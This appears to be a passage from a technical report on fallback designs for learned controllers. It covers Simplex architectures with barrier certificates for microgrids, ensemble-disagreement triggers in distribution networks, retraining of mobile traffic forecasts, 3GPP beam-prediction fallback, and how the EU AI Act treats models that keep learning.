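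The trick works because the system can calculate a stall from the download time and the buffer level alone. A load balancer can't work out how its servers would have handled a queue of 150 requests just by pretending that the queue is that long, because the extra requests would have slowed every later job and set off more duplicates.

Load balancers can get this practice in a simulator. Hè and colleagues, whose search for worst cases exposed the weaknesses of Pensieve, also tested a learned load balancer called Park. On ordinary workloads, its completion times were within 0.3% of those of the best simple heuristic for the same workload, but the gap was 43.5% on the hardest workloads that the search found. Park kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle. As with Pensieve, short rules drawn from the best heuristic's choices closed most of the gap, 79.1% of it in the first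 round. In effect, the system learned from the heuristics what to do in states that Park handled badly, without a real queue filling up. The value of such training depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system, though, as the failure of Fugu's emulator-trained version showed.

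## Electricity networks: fallback backed by proof and fallback triggered by uncertainty

Mao and colleagues chose by hand the queue length at which their simple rule takes over. A bad choice would have made users wait longer for answers. Bad choices are more dangerous in an electricity network, because a controller that lets voltages or currents go outside their limits can damage equipment or cause a power cut. Researchers have therefore tried to derive the switching point, either from a proof or from a collection of situations in which the learned controller did badly.

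The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is the design that relies on proof. It has an advanced controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simpler baseline controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. In the original design, the baseline stayed in control until a person turned the advanced controller back on.

### States from which the baseline can recover

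The baseline's proof holds only if the baseline takes over in time. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated rover that drives between obstacles. The rover's baseline controller brakes as hard as it can, and stopping from speed *v* with deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, that is 0.2 metres. The rover must also stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the paper adds 0.01 metres for what the sensors might miss. The baseline can therefore keep the rover safe at full speed only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away when braking starts, or 0.26 metres at half speed.

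A state is recoverable if the baseline can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. All recoverable states are safe, and the baseline never moves the system from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. A rover travelling at full speed 0.3 metres from a wall is already in an unrecoverable state, even though it has not hit anything. The decision module therefore computes the state that the learned controller's next action would lead to and switches to the baseline if that state is unrecoverable.

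The module returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. At that distance, the rover can't trigger another handover for at least four 0.1-second steps. Like the load balancer's two queue limits, this requirement stops control from switching back and forth.

### A barrier that the voltage cannot cross

A microgrid is a small electricity network with its own generators, which can run connected to the main grid or alone. No braking formula gives its recoverable states, because the generators affect one another's voltages and currents. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a barrier certificate instead. This is a function *h* of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive in every other. While the baseline is in charge, *h* must also satisfy

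d*h*/d*t* + σ(*h*) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it cannot fall at all. If *h* is positive when the baseline takes over, the system never becomes unsafe.

As a simplified example, let *x* be the voltage's deviation from its target, scaled so that the limits are at −1 and 1. Suppose the baseline shrinks any deviation at a rate equal to its size, so d*x*/d*t* = −*x*. Then *h* = 1 − *x*² is a barrier certificate, because *h* is negative only outside the limits, and under the baseline it changes at a rate of 2*x*², so it never decreases.

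The learned controller may push *h* down, so the decision module checks each proposed action. It predicts *h* one control period η ahead from its present value and rates of change:

predicted *h* = *h* + η × d*h*/d*t* + (η²/2) × d²*h*/d*t*² + …

The module stops after a fixed number of terms and subtracts the largest error that stopping there could cause. If the result is zero or less, the baseline takes over.

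Suppose the learned controller's action raises *x* by 10 per second and the period is 3.2 milliseconds. At *x* = 0.9, *h* is 0.19. Using only the first two terms, the module predicts 0.132, with an error of at most 0.001, so it keeps using the learned controller. At *x* = 0.97, *h* is 0.059 and the prediction is −0.003, so the module switches to the fallback even though the voltage is still within its limits.

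The error bound holds only inside the operating range for which engineers calculated it. The module therefore also hands over if the system could leave that range within one period.

Control returns to the learned controller when *h* is at least *m* × η × |d*h*/d*t*| and the system cannot leave its operating range within *m* periods. The first condition means that *h* should stay positive for *m* more periods if it keeps changing at its present rate. Damare and colleagues call this test heuristic. Returning control too early does not endanger the grid, because the check on each proposed action applies again as soon as the learned controller resumes control.

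Engineers find the certificates in advance by computer search. For three microgrids, the certificates were polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms, which a computer can evaluate in every period. An earlier version of Simplex with barrier certificates had to calculate all the states the system could reach in the next period, which takes much more computation.

### Results on a simulated microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested the design on an industry-standard power simulator. The controllers ran the inverter that connects solar panels to the microgrid, and had to keep its voltage within 3% of 480 volts. The baseline was a droop controller, a traditional rule that adjusts voltage in proportion to the difference between an inverter's actual and target power output. The learned controller was a neural network trained for about two hours on a million simulated steps.

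The table gives the average time that each controller needed to bring the voltage close to its target, over 100 runs.

| Microgrid | Learned controller | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms |
| Solar panels and diesel generator, running alone | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms |
| Solar panels, diesel generator and battery, running alone | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms |

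Once the voltage had settled, it also deviated nearly four times as far from the target under the baseline as under the learned controller. The decision module never intervened in the learned controller's runs, so the protection did not reduce performance in ordinary conditions.

A conservative switching condition might hand over control far too early. To check this, the researchers replaced the learned controller with a dummy that kept raising the voltage. On average, the baseline controller took over at 492.1 volts, about three control periods before the voltage would have crossed the 494.4-volt limit.

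They also searched for states in which the learned controller chose a dangerous action but behaved well in very similar ones. Out of 100,000 starting states, they found eight such cases for the simplest microgrid and six and five for the other two. In all 19, the learned controller broke the voltage limit when it ran alone, and the decision module prevented this. With *m* between 2 and 4, control returned to the learned controller after an average of 7 to 19 periods, or roughly 20 to 60 milliseconds.

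### Retraining while the baseline is in charge

While the baseline is in control, the system can retrain the learned controller to correct the mistake that caused the handover. It adds the action that triggered the handover to the training examples, with a penalty of 1,000 points. Damare and colleagues compared two ways of collecting further examples. In off-policy retraining, the system records the baseline's actions and their results. In shadow mode, the learned controller proposes actions without carrying them out, and the system simulates one step to see what each action would have done.

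Both methods helped about equally. The researchers prefer learning from the baseline's actions because it needs no simulation and no model of the grid. The load balancer had to discard all data from its fallback, but this microgrid controller's training method can learn from actions the controller did not choose.

Phan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the microgrid, made the opposite choice and never trained the learned controller on the baseline's actions. They feared that it would merely imitate the baseline and lose its advantage. They also had evidence from a pendulum task, where they tried replacing each dangerous action with the baseline's safe one during training. The resulting controller still chose a dangerous action in all 1,000 test runs. When they instead kept the dangerous actions as penalized examples, the controller chose a dangerous action in none of them.

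The two results can both be right because the training data differed. In the pendulum test, a controller trained from scratch got no data on the consequences of its bad actions. On the microgrid, the training pool kept the penalized action along with the baseline's actions and examples from the original training. Safe examples alone probably do not train a controller to avoid bad actions.

How long the baseline kept control also mattered. With *m* = 2, control returned quickly and the retrained controllers still failed from some of the dangerous states, but with *m* = 3 or 4 they failed from none. For the simplest microgrid, *m* = 3 kept the baseline in control for a total of 88 control periods, or 0.28 seconds. However, the researchers retested the controllers from the same states that had triggered the retraining, so the result does not show that they would avoid other mistakes.

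The rover gives better evidence on new starting points. The baseline took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues ran the unprotected learned controller from 1,000 random positions before and after retraining. Retraining raised the number of runs in which it reached its target from 865 to 970, and cut the number in which it proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to eight. Three million further steps of the original training helped less, because retraining concentrates on situations that the rover actually gets into. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout. Eight failures in 1,000 would also still be too many for a rover without a baseline.

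In a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with diabetes, the baseline turns the pump off. The researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained controller, which needed the baseline in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The pump cannot remove insulin, so turning it off helps only if the controller has not already given too much.

### What the proof depends on

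A proof about the baseline applies to equations that describe the grid. Damare and colleagues compared their equations with the more detailed power simulator, and the voltages differed by at most 0.21%. This is reassuring, but the simulator is also a model, and they leave noise and other uncertainty in the grid's behavior to future work.

The equations also change when equipment connects or disconnects. Each of the three microgrids has its own certificate, and the researchers assume that the battery does not switch between charging and discharging during a run. When they disconnected the diesel generator partway through a run, the learned controller kept the voltage close to its target, but a proof for a grid with a generator does not automatically cover the grid without one. An operator would need a certificate for every configuration and a reliable way to tell which one applies.

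The decision module also needs accurate measurements of the grid's state. In the test with the dummy controller, the handover came at 492.1 volts. If a voltage sensor read 2% too low, the true voltage at that point would be about 502 volts, well above the limit of 494.4, and the grid would be unsafe even though the mathematics was correct.

Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, the certificate covers only the limits engineers wrote into it. A learned controller that wasted fuel but kept the voltage within 3% of its target would never trigger a handover.

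### Handing over when the ensemble disagrees

An operator who also cares about cost needs a broader trigger for fallback. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Ziqi Zhang uses disagreement within an ensemble as the trigger, as Rotman and colleagues did for video. Every hour, the learned controller sets generators, batteries, voltage-regulating equipment and a transformer in a distribution network, the part of the grid that brings power from substations to customers. The larger of the two simulated networks has 907 connection points and needs 286 settings at a time.

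Each network in the ensemble predicts a range of possible future scores and their probabilities, which makes it possible to separate chance from ignorance. If two networks both give scores of 10 and 30 an equal chance, they agree that the outcome is uncertain. That uncertainty comes from the weather or customers' demand, and more training would not remove it. If one network is certain of 10 and the other is certain of 30, at least one of them is wrong. Zhang's measure averages the squared distance of each network's prediction from the ensemble's average prediction. It is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second.

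When the disagreement reaches a threshold, an optimization program takes over from the neural network. It uses a simplified model of the electricity network to find the cheapest settings for the next hour that respect the limits on voltage and current. Unlike the droop controller or the video player's buffer rule, this fallback is not a heuristic. It needs an up-to-date model of the whole electricity network and more computing time than the neural network.

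To set the threshold, Zhang compares the learned controller's results with those of a reference controller in situations that the learned controller did not train on. The comparison gives two gaps, one for breaking the network's limits (the constraint-cost gap) and one for lost reward, which mostly reflects operating cost. Zhang keeps the situations in which the gaps were more than three times the acceptable size and records the ensemble's disagreement in each. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the level of disagreement that a tenth of these harmful situations fall below.

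Suppose ten harmful situations have disagreements of 3, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 18, 22 and 30. A threshold of 8 catches nine of them and misses one. If the operator permits a miss rate of 20%, the threshold rises to 9.

### Three episodes in four

At a permitted miss rate of 10%, the fallback ran in 75.8% of the held-out test episodes, each of which simulates one day. It removed 94.0% of the constraint-cost gap and 90.7% of the reward gap. The fallback ran so often because Zhang sets the threshold using only harmful situations, which fixes the share of those that the trigger must catch but does not limit how many harmless ones it catches. The tests covered many unusual conditions, so the fallback would probably run less often in ordinary service.

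Handing three in four episodes to the optimizer would remove about three quarters of the gap even if they were chosen at random, assuming the optimizer runs each one from start to finish and closes the whole gap in it. This is an estimate, because Zhang reports no comparison with random choice.

| Permitted miss rate | Episodes with fallback | Constraint-cost gap removed | Estimate for random handover |
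|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% | 76% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% | 62% |

The trigger is clearly better than chance. At the stricter setting, it leaves 6% of the gap, a quarter of what random handover would leave. But in both cases the optimizer handles most of the episodes, and the learned controller handles only those in which it was least likely to do badly.

An operator could also run the optimizer all the time, so the learned controller would be useful only if it were faster or planned further ahead. Zhang does not report how long the optimizer takes, but the network needs new settings only once an hour, so even a program that took several minutes might be fast enough. Planning ahead is a better argument for the learned controller, because it trains on its results over the whole day, while the optimizer considers only the next hour. For example, the optimizer might empty a battery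 at noon to save money, although the network will need it in the evening. However, a conventional planner that Zhang ran offline as a reference broke no limits and scored −16.53, better than the −17.58 that the learned controller scored in one of its settings. This suggests that planning ahead does not require a learned model, although an offline planner has more time than a live one.

The case for the learned controller is stronger on the microgrid. It must act every 3.2 milliseconds, which probably rules out a large optimization program, and it is faster and more accurate than the droop controller. It also stays in control far more often, because Simplex switches to the fallback when the grid is close to danger, not when conditions are unfamiliar but safe.

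Zhang's disagreement measure does have an advantage over ordinary novelty detection, mainly in predicting lost reward. Both recognized unfamiliar episodes well. Given one unfamiliar and one familiar episode, the largest ensemble ranked them correctly 98.6% of the time, and the best of four standard detectors did so 97.7% of the time. But the ensemble's disagreement had a correlation of 0.61 with lost reward, while the correlation for the standard detectors was slightly negative.

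### What the threshold depends on

The permitted miss rate applies to the situations Zhang used to set the threshold, which came from artificial events such as surges in demand, sudden losses of solar power and jumps in price. If future disturbances produce less disagreement than these events did, the trigger will miss more of them than the operator permitted.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, express this dependence as a formula. They studied a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway using a neural network to interpret camera images. The network had trained only on clear mornings, so rain or snow could make it fail, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. For an alarm calibrated on past failures,

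chance of missing a failure ≤ δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + *D*

Here δ is the miss rate the engineers choose, *n* is the number of recorded failures, and *D* measures how much later failures differ from the recorded ones, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

With δ at 5% and 50 recorded failures, the limit is about 7% if nothing changes and 37% if *D* is 0.3. More data of the same kind reduces only the middle term, and nobody can calculate *D* in advance because it depends on failures that have not happened yet. Sinha and colleagues drew 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs from the same range of weather, so *D* was zero, and the guarantee held. With a total permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the alarm stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

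Slow physical change in a distribution network is difficult to handle. Zhang lists aging cables, whose resistance gradually increases, among the conditions a controller may face, but the simulated tests vary demand, sunshine, prices and sensor readings, not the cables. With worn cables, the measurements could look familiar and the ensemble could agree on a wrong prediction, so the fallback might not trigger. Even if it did, the optimizer would calculate its settings from the old cable data. The proof for a Simplex baseline would have the same weakness because it also assumes known electrical properties.

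In Zhang's tests, disagreement generally rose when an attacker manipulated the measurements, so the trigger might detect the attack. But like SmartMemory's fallback, the optimizer may then have to use the same false readings.

### Handing over from the wrong place

A fallback can add danger if it begins when the system is in the wrong state. Sinha and colleagues show this with a simulated drone that needs its camera to locate itself. Landing is the obvious fallback if the camera system fails, but it is the most dangerous option if the drone is above a busy road.

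Their solution changes how the drone flies before anything goes wrong. At each step, the drone calculates a normal plan and an emergency plan. The emergency plan must reach a recovery set, a set of states where the drone can stay safe without its camera, such as being on the ground away from the road. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if the camera fails just after that action, the drone can still follow the rest of the emergency plan.

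In the simulation, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed only when it had found an emergency plan that ended on the far side. A comparison drone flew normally and looked for an emergency plan only after the camera had failed. By then it could not reach a safe landing site, and it came down in the forbidden zone. In another test, a drone that made no emergency plans crashed when its camera failed during a landing, while one that had made them abandoned the landing and flew away. These are single examples in which the drones had a perfect failure detector, so they show how the danger arises but not how often.

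To the extent that its model is correct, Simplex avoids this danger by keeping the learned controller in states from which the baseline can recover. Zhang's trigger checks whether the ensemble disagrees, but not whether the optimizer could still keep the network within its limits. The smaller of Zhang's two networks has ten batteries, which together can supply 5 megawatts for about four hours. If the learned controller has emptied them by late afternoon and the ensemble starts to disagree during the evening peak, the optimizer takes over without that reserve and may have no settings that keep the network within all its limits.

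The aircraft can brake and the drone can land, but an electricity network cannot stop without cutting off its customers. An operator could instead follow the drone's example and require the learned controller to keep enough charge in the batteries for the optimizer to get through the evening. This reserve would cost money every day, even when no handover happens, because the controller could no longer use that energy when prices are high.

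## Mobile networks: standards and law for models that change after approval

Each microgrid needed its own proof, and new equipment required new mathematical work. Mobile operators constantly face a similar problem. Their networks grow and their customers' habits change, so a tested and approved model may soon need to change. Both European law and the technical standard for mobile networks have rules for such changes.

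### Four years of forecasts in one city

In *LEAF*, Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2021) measured how forecasting models for a mobile network go out of date. The team, which included three Verizon employees, used two datasets of daily records from base stations in and around a large US city, from January 2018 to March 2022, with 224 measurements in each record. One dataset covers the same 412 base stations throughout, and the other grows to 898 as the operator builds more. The models forecast six of the measurements 180 days ahead, because an operator needs at least that long to plan and build extra capacity.

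The researchers divided the typical size of the error by the range of the values, and considered a result below 0.1 very good. A model trained on data up to July 2018 and never updated had an average error of 0.116 for download volume. Its error was below 0.1 on 473 days in about three years. The error jumped in April 2020, recovered late that year, then rose gradually from March 2021 to a peak in January 2022. Four kinds of model showed the same pattern, and training on a year of data instead of two weeks hardly changed it.

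The jump came with the COVID-19 lockdown, when people stayed at home and used their broadband connections, so the model overestimated mobile traffic. An operator who trusted it might have built equipment that nobody needed. In early 2022 the problem was more local. At base stations with fairly high traffic, errors were more than ten times those on the training data. The worst 5% were mostly in the suburbs, where people had changed how they travelled after the winter break. These explanations are plausible, but they are inferred from when and where the errors occurred.

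LEAF, the researchers' method, first uses a detector to compare recent forecasting errors with earlier ones. When the errors change, it finds which measurements matter most to the forecast and which of their values go with large errors. It then discards some old training samples and draws more from the ranges where the model does badly. The table shows the change in average error on the growing network, compared with never retraining.

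| Retraining | Times retrained | Download volume | Successful connections | Dropped calls | Gaps in voice calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 7 days | 169 | −40% | −48% | +48% | −0.4% |
| Every 30 days | 39 | −31% | −40% | −1% | +3% |
| Every 90 days | 13 | −17% | −27% | +8% | +42% |
| When the detector reacts, on the latest data | 7–25 | −31% | −44% | −7% | −13% |
| LEAF, best setting | 8–33 | −33% | −48% | −7% | −12% |

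Weekly retraining worked well for download volume but badly for dropped calls, which come in bursts. Two weeks of data can easily include an untypical burst, and the new model then predicts more of the same.

Liu and colleagues' tables only partly support their conclusion that LEAF consistently outperforms both periodic and triggered retraining. Weekly retraining, which they left out of the final comparison, did better on download volume, though it took 169 retrainings against LEAF's 30. The LEAF row also uses whichever setting turned out best for each measurement. Most of the benefit on this network came from waiting for the detector to trigger retraining, and choosing the samples added little. Sample choice mattered more on the fixed set of 412 base stations, where plain triggered retraining raised the error for voice gaps by 45% and LEAF lowered it by 6%.

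None of these methods can help with forecasts the operator has already acted on. When the lockdown began, planners had six months of forecasts that assumed normal travel.

Later work has tried to make predictors adapt faster. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) describes a predictor that makes small adjustments while its errors look normal and aggressive updates as soon as they look abnormal. This is the opposite of falling back to simple rules, since the model changes fastest when its data is least familiar. The method also relies heavily on the detector that triggers the switch, and Fentazi, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *AIEurolens*, list sensitivity to noise among the weaknesses of existing detectors.

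### What a phone does after fallback

3GPP, the body that writes mobile standards, publishes its specifications in numbered releases. In Release 18, it examined learned models for the radio link between phone and base station in technical report 38.843, *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface*. It turned part of that study into specifications in Release 19. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* lists the functions as choosing radio beams, predicting the state of the radio channel, and locating the phone.

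A base station can concentrate its signal into narrow beams, and each phone needs the one that reaches it best. Conventionally, the base station sends a test signal on every beam, and the phone measures them all and reports the strongest. Beam prediction uses a learned model, which can save some of this work. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) describes two forms in Release 19, one that predicts the best beam from measurements of a different set of beams, and one that predicts the best beam at a later time from past measurements. If there are 32 beams and the model needs measurements of eight, the phone skips three quarters of the measuring.

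The phone has to take the measurements, because the beams arrive there. The network sets what the phone measures and reports. To check the model, the base station can occasionally send all 32 test signals and compare the strongest beam with the predicted one. If the prediction is usually right in 45 of 50 checks and that number drops to 30, something has changed. Tejas Networks, an equipment maker, describes an arrangement in which the network can then signal the phone to activate, deactivate or switch the learned function, or to fall back. After fallback, the phone measures all 32 beams again, as a phone without a model does.

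This fallback is unusually good because it measures what the model was predicting, so it needs no training data and no assumptions about the street the phone is in. The full measurements also show what the model should have predicted, so engineers can keep scoring the model in shadow mode and collect data for retraining. The load balancer's simple rule offered neither advantage. The drawback is that this fallback needs four times as many measurements in this example.

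The arrangement still has gaps. Tejas Networks describes one approach in which the network manages only the function, such as whether beam prediction is on, and another in which it manages individual models by an identifier. Under the first approach, a phone maker could install a new model without notifying the network, and last week's good record would belong to the previous version.

Timing is another gap. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026) points out that Release 19 supports monitoring and fallback but sets no tight time limit for correcting a problem after monitoring finds it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second, which may be enough to put a building between it and the base station. The gap is real, although the paper has a reason to stress it because it proposes a faster trigger for 6G. *Position Paper* (2025) warns that switching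 or updating small specialised models on a phone adds complexity and delay, and that models on phones can degrade quickly in new radio conditions.

According to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025), 3GPP completed the core radio work for Release 19 in 2025, while work on performance and on conformance tests for phones continues through 2026. The functions therefore entered the standard before their tests were complete.

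A 3GPP discussion paper for a 2025 meeting sets out two options for handling a model that changes after its phone has passed testing. Under "pre-activation functionality/model update testing", each change goes live only after validation. Under "post deployment management based on LCM" (life-cycle management), the change goes live and the network relies on monitoring, switching and fallback. The paper lists open issues for both options and records no choice between them.

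### What the AI Act asks of a model that keeps learning

The EU's AI Act applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements, which cover accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters.

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans, such as a fallback to simple rules, are one way to achieve this, but the article doesn't require them. If a system keeps learning, the provider must also remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. SmartHarvest had such a loop when it gave a customer four cores and then learned that the customer used four. A traffic forecaster could create one on a larger scale. If it predicts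 low demand in a suburb, the operator adds no capacity there, the full base stations cannot carry more traffic, and the next version learns that demand is low.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered the changes.

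The recital describes learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This fits a model that updates itself in service, but it fits less clearly when engineers retrain a model elsewhere and install the result every night. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points to the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Planned retraining could therefore avoid a new assessment wherever it takes place. CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, still treats routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind as a borderline case, since it can shift performance between groups of people. It asks the Commission for clearer criteria.

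The Act contains no template for such a plan. An assessor has to judge versions that do not exist yet, so the provider of a daily retrained traffic forecaster would probably have to fix at least:

- the purpose of the forecasts;
- the sources of training data, the checks on them and the period they cover;
- what retraining may change (the weights) and what it may not (the inputs, the type of model, the surrounding software);
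- the test each version must pass, with limits for the worst areas as well as the average;
- the older version or simple rule that takes over after a failure, and the trigger for it.

CERRE stresses that later performance must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Those limits are hard to choose. If a provider had promised an average error below 0.1, the frozen model's error in the US city would have exceeded that limit for long periods, even though nobody had changed the model. Article 43(4) would therefore have required a new assessment only if the provider made a repair outside the plan. The Act's separate duty to monitor systems after sale could still have exposed the problem.

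A provider can avoid some of this by writing a broad plan. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, since a broad one costs more at the start but avoids reassessments later. However, the assessor's approval guarantees little if the plan allows almost any error.

### Is a network controller a safety component?

These duties matter to a mobile operator only if its model is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret this category narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical.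 Public mobile networks, cloud services and content delivery networks can qualify as critical digital infrastructure, but most of the learned models that run them are not safety components. The draft classes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not systems that optimise a network or predict its load.

On this reading, the Verizon forecasts, beam prediction and SmartHarvest would not count as safety components. Cloudflare's bot detector probably wouldn't either, because the draft excludes systems used only for cybersecurity. A controller that keeps the voltage in an electricity network within safe limits is more likely to qualify. Even then, under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the physical harm. A good fallback might therefore take the learned model out of the high-risk category, which would also remove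 the legal duty to be robust.

The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes a second route in the Commission's draft guidelines, for systems that have no safety purpose but whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. A network controller could fall under this route if its failure blocked emergency calls. However, the draft's chapter on critical infrastructure distinguishes effects on a service's availability from physical harm, which suggests that such a controller would not be covered. The Act's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also narrows the idea of a safety function. Recital 7 ties that function to the provider's intended purpose and excludes systems that serve only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient. The exclusion of ordinary network controllers looks fairly secure, though the Commission's guidelines were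 still a draft and predate the amendment.

The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. So in October 2026 neither Article 15(4) nor Article 43(4) applies yet. Systems already on the market when the duties start will have a grace period under Article 111(2), which ends if their design changes significantly. This gives a provider a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even where retraining would improve it.

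### Approving a version or approving a process

The standard and the law divide the work of inspection differently.

| | 3GPP | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Conformance tests of the phone, still in progress in 2026 | Assessment of the system and of its planned changes |
| When the model changes | Two options in 2025: test the update first, or rely on monitoring | New assessment only for an unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose |
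| When the model does badly | The network can switch models or fall back | The provider must monitor and correct; a backup plan is optional |

The first 3GPP option is to inspect each version, while the second relies on a process for managing versions, as does the Act's exception for planned changes.

Inspecting versions means that the tests apply to the model people will actually use, and it leaves the operator with a checked version to go back to. The usual objection is that inspection is too slow for 3GPP's scale, where every phone maker could have several models, each changing on its own schedule. The objection is weaker for an operator's own forecasts. Retraining all six forecasts in the US city every week would have produced 1,014 versions in a little over three years. LEAF, in its simplest setting on the fixed set of base stations, produced 153, or about one every eight days. A team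 that needs a week per version could almost keep up with that, at least until something like a lockdown made several forecasts fail together.

The stronger objection is that a version can pass its test and then become wrong while in service, as the 2018 model did, and a rule that makes every repair slow and expensive also keeps bad models running.

Approving a process for changing a model lets the provider make repairs quickly and requires it to decide in advance what counts as failure. But evidence that a process works for one forecast doesn't easily carry over to another. Weekly retraining cut the error for download volume by 40% but raised it by 48% for dropped calls. An assessor who had seen only the first result would have approved a procedure that made the dropped-call forecast worse than leaving it alone. A model can also stay within limits on average error while failing locally, as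 happened in the suburbs.

A planned change to one model can cause trouble in a system that nobody touched. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one model's risk scores feed several others. An update improves the scores, and the models that use them start to receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. Similarly, suppose a mobile network's forecaster has always predicted 10% too much traffic, and a second controller switches off any base stations not needed for the forecast traffic. Retraining removes the error, so the forecaster passes every test more easily. But the error had also kept spare capacity running, and without it customers lose service whenever demand is slightly above the forecast.

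For beam prediction, it seems reasonable to approve the process for updating a model rather than each new version. Mistakes show up as soon as the phone measures all the beams, and the phone can then switch to the conventional method, although 3GPP should set a time limit for the switch. This approach seems a poor choice for capacity forecasts, because the operator finds out whether a forecast was right half a year later, and switching to a fallback then can't remove equipment that has already been built. An operator planning 180 days ahead also has time to spend a week inspecting the model version used for the plan.
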